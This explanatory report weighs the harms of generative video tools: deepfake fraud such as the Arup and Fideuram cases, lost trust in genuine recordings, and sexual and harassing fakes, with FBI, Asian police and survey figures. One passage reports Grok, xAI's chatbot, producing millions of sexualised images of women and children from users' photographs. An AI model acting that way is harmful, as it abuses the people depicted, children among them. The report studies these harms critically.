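# Do generative video tools do more harm through fraud against individuals or through lost trust in recordings?

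## What are the two kinds of harm, and what would make one of them the main one?

Generative video tools are programs that use machine learning to make or alter video from a text prompt, a photograph or live camera footage. People use them for advertising, film work, jokes and messages to colleagues. A generated or altered video that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did is called a deepfake, a term that also covers still images and sound. The tools can do two different kinds of harm, which two invented cases illustrate.

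A payments clerk joins a video call with three strangers who are using computer-generated faces to look like her finance director and two colleagues. The fake director tells her to send $400,000 to a new supplier by the end of the day, and she does.

In another town, a resident films a planning official taking an envelope of cash from a builder. The video is genuine, but the official says it was made with AI. Local people have seen so many convincing fakes that year that they shrug, and he keeps his job.

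The clerk's employer has suffered a direct harm, meaning loss or injury to an identifiable person or firm from a particular fake. Fraud, impersonation and harassment are all kinds of direct harm. The official's town suffers from generalised distrust, which means that people trust all recordings less, including genuine ones. The official profited from the existence of fakes even though nobody had made one of him, a gain that researchers call the liar's dividend.

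*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, describes a real case similar to the clerk's. In January 2024, criminals used AI-generated participants in a video conference to obtain $25 million in transfers from Arup, a British engineering firm. In both cases the fake deceives an individual and a company loses the money, so "fraud against individuals" has to include people deceived at work.

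### What the tools do

The clerk's callers used a face-swapping program, which finds the face in each webcam frame and replaces it with somebody else's while keeping the caller's head movements and expressions. A virtual camera, which shows up in the calling software as an ordinary webcam, then feeds the altered picture into the call. This no longer takes special equipment. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), a study of identity checks, reports 72 sessions of live swapping with two existing programs, all on a single computer with one consumer graphics card.

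Lip-syncing changes less of the picture. It starts from real footage, such as an old interview, and redraws the mouth to fit a new soundtrack. Face animation can work from a single portrait. In 2023, for experiments reported in *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) gave a program one small picture of a face and a video of a presenter, and the program produced the pictured face making the presenter's movements. PPC Land's *Google Vids gains Gemini Omni editing and avatars for paid users only* describes a consumer version now available, in which a user uploads a selfie and a short voice recording, types a message, and gets a video of their likeness speaking it.

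Text-to-video tools need no footage. The user describes a scene and the program generates all of it, including people, weather and camera movement. The newest systems combine generating and editing. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* describes a model that accepts any mix of text, images, audio and video, and lets the user revise the clip by conversation. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, reports that the model's November 2026 successor makes clips of up to 15 seconds with more natural speech, and that free users can try some of its features. A text-to-video clip of a flood that never happened is not a deepfake, because it shows no real person, but it can still make people trust recordings less.

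Voice cloning, a separate technique from video generation, makes synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person, with or without a picture. Wegmann and colleagues trained their 2023 clone on about 14 minutes of recorded sentences, and real-time cloning now runs on consumer hardware, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*. Many statistics on "deepfake fraud" count both voice and video scams. They therefore include harm done without a video tool, as when a grandmother pays a caller who has used AI to clone her grandson's voice.

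### How realistic the fakes are

The best recent test of whole-scene video is *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026). In November 2025, the researchers showed 973 American adults 18 short clips each, half genuine and half generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants judged 61.5% of the AI clips and 63.5% of the genuine ones correctly, while guessing would give 50%. The weakest quarter of participants got 45% right and felt, on average, 62% certain.

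How often viewers recognise AI video depends heavily on the tool. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 36 clips to 87 viewers. The viewers recognised 43% of the text-to-video clips from Veo 3 as AI, but 79% of the clips that a different program had animated from a still image. These percentages are rough because the study used six clips for each technique.

Neither experiment resembles the clerk's call, because the clips were silent and mostly showed scenes or strangers, whereas she knew the faces. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (Arisoy, Huq and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that familiarity protects viewers. Participants accepted about 27% of manipulated celebrity clips as authentic, and about 32% when the face was familiar. Those fakes came largely from an older collection of face swaps, so the figures are weak evidence of what current tools can do.

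Sound may make generated video either easier or harder to detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of risks from general-purpose AI, cites a study in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases, but it adds that video and audio together seem easier to detect than audio alone. This evidence is also dated. OpenAI has since announced the end of Sora, as Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported in March, and the Veo 3 used in these tests is no longer Google's newest video model. The scores probably overstate how well viewers would detect videos made with the tools of December 2026.

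### Misses and false alarms

A viewer can mistake a fake for a genuine recording, which is a miss, or judge a genuine recording fake, which is a false alarm. The table applies the accuracy rates that Xue and colleagues measured to 100 recordings, half of them fake.

| | Viewer says "fake" | Viewer says "genuine" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 fakes | 31 caught | 19 misses |
| 50 genuine recordings | 18 false alarms | 32 accepted |

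These numbers depend on both the viewer's sensitivity and their response bias. Response bias is a tendency to favour one answer, and sensitivity is how well the viewer tells fakes from genuine recordings, apart from that tendency. A viewer who calls every recording fake will never miss a fake but has no sensitivity.

Psychologists usually measure sensitivity as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of fakes the viewer catches, F is the share of genuine recordings the viewer mistakes for fakes, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of zero. The table gives 0.66, the same as the average Xue and colleagues report across their participants. Response bias is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is positive when the viewer leans towards "genuine" and negative when they lean towards "fake". In this experiment it was almost exactly zero.

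The two are easy to confuse. Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that their viewers tended to assume clips were AI-generated, but their own averages do not support this. Viewers judged about 43% of the AI clips to be real and only 36% of the real clips to be AI-generated.

Fraud depends on misses, as when the clerk took a fake for genuine and sent the bank transfer. Distrust consists of false alarms, together with milder cases in which a viewer believes a genuine recording less without deciding that it is fake. A few alarming articles could make the viewer in the table more suspicious without making her any better at spotting fakes. If her d′ stays at 0.66 and her misses fall from 19 to 9, then on the standard model her false alarms rise from 18 to about 30. She is now much harder to defraud, but she disbelieves most of the genuine recordings she sees, and her total of correct answers has fallen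 from 63 to 61.

In an experiment by Ternovski and colleagues with 3,321 participants, warnings about deepfakes lowered the credibility of media in general without improving participants' ability to identify fakes. *The harm of deepfakes* (2025), a review of 28 papers on psychological and behavioural effects, classifies this result under "trust". Suspicion can also rise when nobody has been deceived. In *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues showed clearly labelled AI videos to one group and human-made videos to another, 100 people in all, and then showed human-made videos to everyone. The group that had started with AI videos reported more doubt about the genuine ones that followed. The study is small and measures what people reported straight after viewing, so it doesn't show how long the doubt lasts.

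Better sensitivity would reduce both errors at once instead of trading one for the other, and so would a check that does not depend on the picture. For example, the clerk could have called her director on a number she already had. Software that spots fakes might also help, but it is not a simple solution. Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* describes research in which programs did far better than people on still images, while people may still have done better on video.

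The number of errors of each kind also depends on the base rate, which is the share of the recordings someone meets that are fake. The table sets it at 50%, as experiments often do. If only 2 recordings in 100 were fake and the viewer judged as before, she would miss about one fake and reject about 35 genuine recordings. Real viewers are unlikely to keep judging that way. Outside a laboratory nobody asks them to judge every clip, and most of the time they presumably assume that a video is what it appears to be, so they would reject a smaller share of genuine recordings and miss a larger share of fakes than the table shows.

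### Victims who fit neither box

Some fakes do harm even when everyone knows they are fake. When classmates share a fake nude of a schoolgirl, it helps her little that they know a program made it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI-made content can cause harm even when its origin is clear, so detection alone cannot address every risk.

The same document lists scams, blackmail, defamation and psychological abuse as uses of fake content against individuals. Only scams strictly require someone to mistake the fake for a real recording, though defamation usually works better when people do. Blackmail requires a victim who knows the event never happened but fears that other people will believe the fake, or just see it. Bullying can work even if nobody believes the fake.

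The choice between fraud and lost trust therefore leaves out a large class of victims who have lost neither money nor faith in recordings. A fairer comparison is between all direct harm, including fraud, and general distrust of recordings. Counting these victims also changes what a remedy can achieve. A perfect detector would put fraudsters out of business and reassure people who doubt recordings, but it would do little for the schoolgirl.

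### Three meanings of "mainly"

The question of whether generative video tools do more harm through fraud or through lost trust in recordings can be read in three ways, and the answer can depend on the reading.

The main harm could be the one that is larger in total today. That depends on how many people each harm reaches and how badly it hurts them, and both are poorly counted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crime are limited, partly because embarrassed victims and firms do not report it. Distrust leaves even fewer records, because people don't file complaints about having wrongly disbelieved a video.

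The main harm could be the one that is worse per case. By that measure fraud is clearly worse, since Arup lost $25 million and a person who wrongly doubts a clip of a storm usually loses nothing. But the total also depends on the number of cases. In an invented example, 1,000 frauds at $20,000 each cost $20 million. If 50 million people each waste two minutes checking a genuine clip, and their time is worth $20 an hour, the cost is about $33 million. Distrust then does more harm in total, even though each fraud costs about 30,000 times as much as each check. A few cases of distrust are also very harmful, such as a jury refusing to believe a genuine recording of a crime.

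The main harm could also be the one that is growing faster. Reported incidents involving AI-generated content have increased markedly since 2021, according to a database maintained by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That count includes images as well as video, and part of the rise may come from more reporting. No comparable count of false alarms exists. The two harms need not grow together. Fraud grows as convincing tools get cheaper and more criminals use them, while distrust can grow with every fake that people see or hear about, including those labeled as fake and those that fooled nobody.

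## How much money is stolen with deepfakes, and how much of it depends on video?

Americans reported losing $893 million in 2025 to crimes with some connection to AI, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, a tally of complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The report came out in April and was the first edition to give losses from AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI doesn't separate video from cloned voices or chatbot-written text, so the total doesn't show how much of the theft depended on video. How each scheme works is a better guide, because some need a moving face and others need only a voice or a message.

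### What the fake does in each scheme

Investment scams take the most money, and they use video mainly as advertising. A fraudster lip-syncs footage of a politician, celebrity or business leader to a new script and posts the result on social media. Bloomberg's *Deepfakes of Singapore PM used to sell crypto and permanent residency programme* (2025) describes one such campaign.

The rest of the scheme needs little video. Scammers move the victim to a messaging app and into a group where supposed experts discuss trades. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), other scammers in the group pose as members and praise the advice. The victim pays money into a fake trading platform that displays invented profits, and the scammers may offer loans so the victim can put in more. When the victim tries to withdraw, the scammers demand taxes and fees, then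 disappear.

Scammers therefore use the clip to recruit victims, then get the money through conversation. In many of these scams, they recruit by text message or through a dating app instead, without a clip. The FBI says that scammers also use AI to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each target, which may matter as much as the advertisement.

Evidence from Hong Kong suggests that deepfake clips are hard to link to financial losses. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, lists 21 deepfake clips of officials or celebrities that police had found or heard about since the previous November. Nobody had reported losing money as a direct result of them. Perhaps the clips failed, platforms took them down in time, or people who lost money weeks later never thought to mention a video.

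A romance scammer who has been sending another person's photographs cannot appear on a video call, and repeated excuses for avoiding one are a familiar warning sign. Live face-swapping lets the scammer appear with the face from the photographs, which also helps in investment scams that start as a courtship. The FBI's account of AI in romance scams covers fake profiles, chatbot scripts and cloned voices, but it gives no figure for live swaps. Either few victims encounter live swaps, or the swaps work well enough that victims don't report them.

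Some fraudsters pose as executives to target employees who can make payments. Police call this business email compromise because the request to pay a new account usually comes by email. A fake face or voice seems to confirm the request. In a May 2024 case from the Hong Kong reply, an employee of a trading company received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer, then joined a video conference that lasted nearly 30 minutes. The fake executive told the employee to transfer almost HK$4 million, about half a million US dollars. Police believe the suspect had altered public footage beforehand and played it during the meeting.

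Family-emergency scams are mostly carried out by phone. A caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a grandchild who needs money at once. The voice is enough, and a picture would give the victim something else to check. Some fake kidnappings do use pictures, and the FBI has issued an alert about altered "proof-of-life" media in ransom demands.

Some fraudsters instead apply for jobs at the companies they target. The FBI describes online interviews in which the applicant's lips do not match the voice, or a cough has no matching movement on screen. These fraudsters generally want access to the company's computer network, so the financial losses employers report are a poor guide to the damage.

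An online lender may check a customer's identity by comparing their face on camera with an identity document, which requires no conversation. A criminal with a stolen document can use a face swap to pass this check. Hong Kong police arrested nine people in August 2023 over a syndicate suspected of applying for loans in this way. Video was central to the method, but the sum was only HK$200,000, or about $26,000.

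### What Americans reported

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints about online crime in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 (2.2%) carried the AI label, with losses of $893.3 million (4.3% of the total). The table shows the complaint types most relevant to deepfakes, with shares calculated from the FBI's figures.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all AI-related losses | AI-related share of all losses from this crime |
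|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 70.7% | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| Identity theft | 460 | $1.6 million | 0.2% | 0.9% |
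| Harassment and stalking | 763 | $1.4 million | 0.2% | 5.2% |

Not every complaint has a crime type. The full list of types accounts for about 13,500 of the AI-related complaints and $799 million of the losses. The FBI's totals for all online crime have a similar gap.

The grandparent scam may be the best-known use of voice cloning. It and other scams involving a relative in distress fall under romance and confidence fraud. The FBI puts losses from these distress scams at over $5 million, though its wording doesn't make clear whether all of that involved a cloned voice. Even if all of it did, the losses would be less than 1% of the AI-related total.

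The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $39,900, nearly double the $20,700 average for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes, since investment scams cause large losses and make up a large part of the AI-related group. Among investment complaints alone, the average was about $145,000 for those labeled AI-related and $118,500 overall. Some of the remaining gap might exist because people who lose more money describe the crime in more detail.

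Older people do not stand out much either. *New FBI Report*, from AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, attributes $352 million of the AI-related losses, or 39%, to older adults. People aged 60 and over suffered 37% of all losses reported to the FBI. The gap would probably be wider if deepfakes were especially good at deceiving older people, assuming older victims were as willing as younger ones to mention AI.

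Financial losses are a poor measure of the harm from harassment or from extortion with sexual fakes. The 763 harassment complaints account for 3.4% of the AI-related complaints but less than 0.2% of the losses.

### Why the FBI figure could be too high or too low

The $893 million figure is too broad a measure of fraud with generated video. A complaint can carry the AI label because a scammer used a chatbot to write emails, or cloned a voice but never showed a face. Some victims may also blame AI when the scammer used only an ordinary photograph and lies, since victims are poorly placed to establish how the fraud was done.

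The figure also leaves out cases in which the victim never noticed the AI. In a test by Xue and colleagues, viewers missed more than a third of AI clips even though they knew they had to judge them. A victim who eventually learns that the investment was fake may never learn that the celebrity's endorsement was AI-generated.

The two errors can be put into one formula. Let L be the losses with the AI label, v the share of them that really involved generated video, and n the share of all reported video-fraud losses that carry the label. Reported losses from video fraud are then

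V = L × v ÷ n.

The FBI's $893 million overstates video fraud if the share of labelled losses that involved video is smaller than the share of video fraud that got the label, and understates it if that share is larger. Nobody has measured either share, so the fractions here are invented. If a fifth of the labelled losses involved video and half of the video fraud got the label, video fraud would come to about $357 million. With three-fifths and one-fifth instead, it would be about $2.7 billion. Both results are compatible with what the FBI published.

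The FBI is probably right that victims miss some uses of AI, but total investment losses don't show how much they miss. The FBI argues that $632 million is too low because investment losses totalled $8.6 billion, which it takes as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. The gap between those figures would be the same if most investment scams used no AI.

### The $6.3 billion estimate

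A larger number has circulated since July. The updated edition of the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) puts the true cost of AI-enabled crime in 2025 at $6.3 billion. The Federation, a consumer advocacy group, multiplied the FBI's $893 million by 7.1, reasoning that only about 14% of fraud victims report to the authorities (1 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 7.1).

The 14% comes from a US government survey of 51,200 adults about financial fraud in 2017. The survey was careful, but it predates the current tools and had no separate questions about AI fraud. The multiplier also corrects only for victims who never went to the authorities, not for those who reported a crime without noticing the AI. It applies to fraud using chatbot emails and cloned voices as well as video.

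More seriously, the survey counted incidents, whereas the estimate is in dollars. In its original March edition, the Consumer Federation of America acknowledges that large losses may be more likely to reach the authorities, but it defends the assumption that the share of dollars reported equals the share of incidents reported. The effect could be large. If 14 of 100 victims report losses averaging $40,000, and the other 86 have unreported losses averaging $5,000, the reported total is $560,000 and the true total is $990,000, so the right multiplier is about 1.8.

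The Federation calls its choice of a 14% reporting rate conservative and its findings a minimum. Some of the surveys it cites do show lower rates. In one from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, only 2.6% of victims had complained to a government agency, which would raise the estimate to about $34 billion. But the Federation also cites a 2025 Pew Research Center poll in which 26% of people who had lost money to an online scam or attack said they had contacted law enforcement. At that rate, the estimate falls to $3.4 billion. Adjusting reported losses upward is surely right, since many victims don't report them, but the size of the adjustment is very uncertain. The $6.3 billion figure is an estimate rather than a count of recorded losses.

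The Consumer Federation of America's headline figure of $148.2 billion for all online crime already includes AI-enabled fraud, so the $6.3 billion should not be added to it. The total is the FBI's full $20.877 billion, which includes the AI cases, multiplied by 7.1. The Federation's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), nevertheless says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion".

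### What police in Asia have counted

Hong Kong's police have kept separate statistics on deepfake fraud since 2023, which are useful for checking more alarming claims. The legislator who prompted the June 2024 reply mentioned a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong in the first quarter of that year. The police had recorded three cases in all. Two were the loan syndicate and the trading company, and the third was a theft of about HK$200 million, 98% of the money stolen in the three cases.

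A tenfold rise is possible if the study counted something broader, such as failed attempts, and it is easy to reach from a very small base. A forecast that extends such a growth rate, whether from a consultancy or a seller of detection software, is not evidence of money stolen.

Hong Kong's largest single fraud in the first nine months of 2025 cost HK$145 million (about $19 million), according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*. Scammers used a deepfake to impersonate an acquaintance of the victim and redirect transfers of virtual assets. The case made up 2.6% of the HK$5.64 billion lost to all fraud in that period. The deepfake may have imitated only the acquaintance's voice, so the case may not have involved video.

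The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (July 2026) shows that the count then fell to zero, with no deepfake-related scams among the 11,565 technology crimes recorded between January and May 2026, which cost HK$2.07 billion. This is evidence against a flood of deepfake fraud, at least in Hong Kong. But the count includes only cases in which somebody recognised the deepfake, and police do not look for AI in every crime. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11*, another written reply from July, states that they keep no figures on blackmail with AI because AI is a tool and not a category of crime.

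Singapore's police do not count deepfake cases. The Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Number of Scams Perpetuated Through Deepfake Video and Images* (2024) said that police had received some reports but "the number is not high". Asked again in July 2026, the minister explained in the ministry's *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content* (2026) that identifying AI content typically takes a more detailed forensic examination, which an investigation may not need.

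Total fraud losses are only indirect evidence of how much is stolen with deepfakes. In Hong Kong, they fell by 11.3% in 2025, to about HK$8.1 billion, according to the Hong Kong Police Force's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* reports a fall of 17.9% in 2025, to S$913.1 million, and losses there fell by another 17.9% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. American losses rose by 26% in 2025. Deepfake tools improved over this period, so better fakes evidently do not push up total fraud everywhere, although they may have kept losses in Hong Kong and Singapore from falling further. Singapore's police credit the fall there to measures such as blocking phone lines and putting new duties on online platforms.

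Singapore's losses to business email compromise, by contrast, almost tripled, from S$19.5 million in the first half of 2025 to S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026. The Singapore Police Force now mentions "digital manipulation" as one method, alongside fake and hijacked email accounts, but the common variants it describes are still emails with new bank details and requests for gift cards. Annual losses also vary widely, with S$88.5 million lost in 2024 and S$35.3 million in 2025, so a few large cases could explain the rise.

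### Arup and Fideuram

Two very large thefts show what video can add to a false-executive scheme, and how much criminals can steal without it.

The HK$200 million case in Hong Kong's statistics is evidently the fraud against Arup, the engineering firm that lost $25 million in January 2024. The Hong Kong Government does not name the company, but the date, the sum and the British head office match. A fraudster posing as the head office's chief financial officer emailed an employee an invitation to a group video conference about confidential transactions. The employee then authorised transfers to five local bank accounts.

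The police believe that the fraudsters in this case made the conference in advance from video and audio of the executive that they had downloaded from the internet, although people often attribute the fraud to live face-swapping. Nobody on the screen could respond to the employee. After giving the instruction, the fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining payment instructions by instant message. The video had to last only long enough to make those messages believable, which is technically much easier than holding a conversation behind a false face, but one unexpected question might have exposed the recording.

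Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest bank. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), Fideuram's then chairman received a WhatsApp message in February that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. He then received a phone call confirming the instruction, in which the callers used AI to copy the voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm. On the chairman's orders, his finance department sent €95 million ($108 million) in a series of transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

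Reuters mentions no video in its account. The voice seemed to confirm a written request, as the recorded conference did at Arup. It may have been more persuasive because it seemed to belong to someone other than the sender of the request, so the chairman appeared to have the word of two people in two organisations. The fraudsters controlled both channels, which is why a call-back check has to use a number that the caller did not supply.

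Reuters' sources said that authorities had recovered roughly €53 million and that some €36 million was still missing, which leaves €6 million of the reported total unaccounted for. The gap may come from rounding or from money that was frozen but not returned, but Reuters does not explain it. The account also rests on two unnamed people, and both Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment.

Even with that uncertainty, the theft without video was about four times as large as the one with it. The €36 million still missing, about $41 million, is more than Arup's entire loss. Voice cloning has also worked on wealthy individuals in Italy. Reuters reports that in 2025 fraudsters imitating a minister's voice persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad, which he later got back.

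Two cases cannot establish which method is used to steal more money overall, or whether either theft would have happened without AI, but they show how easily one case can change an annual total. The $25 million stolen from Arup equals most of the $30.3 million that American victims reported losing in 2025 to business email compromise involving AI. Adding a theft the size of Fideuram's, which involved no video, would have more than quadrupled that total.

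## How much harm do sexual and harassing fakes do?

Most victims of sexual and harassing fakes lose no money, so researchers have to measure the harm by counting victims and asking them what happened. This is difficult because some victims never learn that the fake exists and others tell nobody.

### Why a label does not undo the harm

Suppose a man puts a colleague's face into a pornographic video and sends it round the office with the caption "made with AI". Like the schoolgirl whose classmates know her nude picture is fake, the colleague gets little help from the caption. Her coworkers have still watched a sexual scene with her face in it, and she doesn't know where the file will be sent next.

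The video may also change how her colleagues think of her. Harris (2021) argues in *Video on demand* that a deepfake can create a mental association between a person and an act even in viewers who don't believe the act happened. Her colleagues know she never made the film, but they may still think of it whenever she gives a presentation. Distrusting a video's source can protect viewers from the false belief, but not necessarily from the association.

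The evidence for this is indirect. *The harm of deepfakes* reviews seven experiments by Hughes and colleagues, with 2,558 participants, in which deepfakes changed both participants' stated opinions of the person shown and their automatic attitudes toward that person. The review classes these experiments under the consequences of deception, so they are weak evidence about viewers who know a video is fake.

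Harris applies the same idea to a puzzle raised by the philosopher Carl Öhman. If sexual fantasies are not wrong, why is it wrong to make a sexual deepfake that nobody else will ever see? Harris's partial answer is that the maker won't come to believe the video but may form a stronger association from it than from a fantasy. This psychological assumption might be false. De Ruiter (2021) doesn't rely on it and argues that deepfakes are wrong when they portray people in ways they would be unwilling to be portrayed.

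The choice between these views affects the count. If portraying a woman without her consent is enough to wrong her, then a fake wrongs her even if she never hears of it, but surveys can only count people who know about the fakes.

Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, describe several wrongs to the person shown, including "virtual domination," or making a real person's likeness perform sexual acts on demand. On the Reddit forum where deepfakes began, users requested videos of particular actresses in particular acts. Neither the actress whose face appeared nor the performer whose body appeared had agreed, so one video could wrong two women. Labeling a video as fake doesn't remove the wrong of virtual domination, which lies in controlling the person's likeness.

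Rini and Cohen use "illocutionary harm" for cases in which someone has to say something they did not want to say. For example, an obscene deepfake of a politician might circulate that almost everyone recognises as fake. Comedians joke about it and reporters hint at it until she calls a press conference to deny it. In their view, this harms her even if everyone believes her at once, because somebody else has forced her to speak on the subject. A fake can do this even when its content is true. If someone fakes a video of an actor coming out as gay, and the actor is gay but private about it, the actor must either lie or confirm it.

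Rumours and forged letters could always do the same, and Rini and Cohen accept that these harms are old in principle. But they argue that, in practice, a rival at work or a bored teenager can now cause them with an ordinary computer and no particular skill.

Rini and Cohen's most speculative case, "panoptic gaslighting", does depend on deception. An abuser keeps showing the victim slightly altered videos of the victim's own life until the victim stops trusting their memory. Rini and Cohen cite an experiment in which people who saw faked footage of themselves cheating in a gambling game were willing to sign false confessions. A label that the victim trusted would help, and so would a habit of doubting recordings.

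### How many people report it

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) provides an early baseline from a mid-2023 survey. Two newer surveys asked specifically about AI. RMIT University in Australia led one of adults in three countries, which the Chinese news agency Xinhua covers in *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026). Adelaide University ran the other, among teenagers, and Xinhua reports its main results in *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026).

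| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues, mid-2023 | 16,693 adults in ten countries | Someone digitally altered the respondent's face or body to make a nude or sexual image, without permission | 8.0% |
| RMIT University, published November 2026 | More than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States | Someone used AI to make or alter an intimate image of the respondent without consent, shared one, or threatened to | 7% |
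| Adelaide University, early 2026 | Almost 2,000 Australians aged 16 to 18 | AI-related online sexual victimisation of the respondent or a close friend before the age of 18 | At least 4% |

The two surveys of adults asked about anything that had happened since the respondent turned 18. Their results look similar but measure different things, because the 2023 question did not mention AI and so includes a head pasted onto a body with ordinary editing software. Umbach and colleagues also cite a much lower figure, 1.2%, for people who said someone had made a sexual deepfake of them. It comes from the same survey's follow-up questions, which covered only video.

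These surveys therefore can't be used to show that this abuse fell from 8% to 7%, or that it rose sixfold from 1.2%. The RMIT survey covers still images and threats as well as video, in a different set of countries. The abuse has probably increased since 2023, because the tools have become much easier to use.

Loose labels cause a similar problem with another figure. *The harm of deepfakes* reports that 14% of 6,109 people surveyed by Flynn and colleagues had experienced sexual abuse with deepfakes. But Umbach and colleagues describe research by Flynn's team as covering digitally altered images, a much wider category.

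The 4% figure for teenagers includes those whose close friends were victims. If each respondent has several close friends, far fewer than 4% may have been victims themselves. The Adelaide researchers also found that AI played a part in more than a quarter of cases in which someone shared sexual images without consent, so it's already common in this kind of abuse among young people.

All these surveys miss people who don't know that a fake of them exists. They can also overcount. If 2% of the people with nothing to report ticked "yes" carelessly or as a joke, those answers would make up more than a quarter of a 7% result.

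### How much of it is video

People often say that more than 90% of deepfakes are pornographic. Rini and Cohen give the figure as 96% and credit it to DeepTrace, a digital security firm whose 2019 count covered deepfake videos its researchers could find online. At the time, according to Rini and Cohen, the technology was a niche interest mostly confined to pornography communities.

The figure is now a poor guide. Consumer apps have since let people make fake clips as jokes and greetings, so the pornographic share has probably fallen even as the number of sexual fakes has grown. A count of online videos also leaves out still images, live face swaps on private calls and files sent directly to victims. Even an accurate share of videos wouldn't measure harm, because one clip may disrupt a victim's life for a year and another may never be watched.

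The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed, has published newer counts that separate video from still images. Its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* records 3,443 realistic AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Analysts placed 65% of them in the most severe category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI.

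The Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-generated still images of child sexual abuse fell by about a third in 2025, while its count of videos rose more than 260-fold. The foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 images and videos for 2025, up 14% on the year before, which implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them stills. Only 4,586 of the 2025 items were stills, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

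Some people making this material may have switched to video as better open-source tools appeared. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation report seeing this shift, though they don't record it systematically. The Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* also warns that its totals depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. A 260-fold rise in what analysts found is strong evidence of growth, but it doesn't mean that offenders made 260 times as many videos.

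Still images have since increased again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Foundation identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. That comparison uses a 2025 total of 4,512, slightly below the total in the annual data. The half-year count excludes video, so it can't show whether video is still growing faster.

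None of these figures is a count of victims. Some of the material alters photographs of real children, while some may show children who don't exist, and one child can appear in many files.

### Grok and mass production

In early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sexualised photographs of women and children with its one-click feature for editing still images on the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them showed children.

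These numbers are estimates that the Center, a campaign group, made from a sample. They are counts of pictures, and a user could make many of the same person. "Sexualised" also covers more than nude or illegal pictures. The 23,000 pictures of children are five times the number of AI stills that the Internet Watch Foundation identified in all of 2025, but the Foundation counts only material its analysts have assessed as criminal.

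Earlier abusers had to find a specialist program or pay somebody who had one. Grok's editing tool was part of the network where people already posted their photographs. Viewers who saw Grok make a picture had no reason to think it was genuine, so most of the harm in this episode probably didn't involve deception.

X restricted Grok's photo editing amid concern about the images, according to a headline in The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026). The company could do that because it controlled the service, but it could not have recalled a program that people had already downloaded.

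### Extortion with fabricated images

Blackmailers once had to steal a nude picture or trick the victim into sending one. Now they can fake one from an ordinary photograph on a public profile, so people who have never taken a nude picture can also become targets.

Threats of this kind were common before the current tools. In the 2023 survey, 14.5% of adults said someone had threatened to share a nude or sexual image of them. *Sextortion* (Henry, 2024) reports that 4.8% of the same respondents admitted making such a threat. The survey did not separate real images from fabricated ones, so its figures are only an upper limit on extortion with fakes at that time.

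Report Remove, a British service, lets under-18s report nude or sexual images of themselves. By October 2026 it had received 420 reports that year in which children believed someone had faked or altered the image, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. The children may sometimes be wrong about how the image was made, and not every report involves blackmail.

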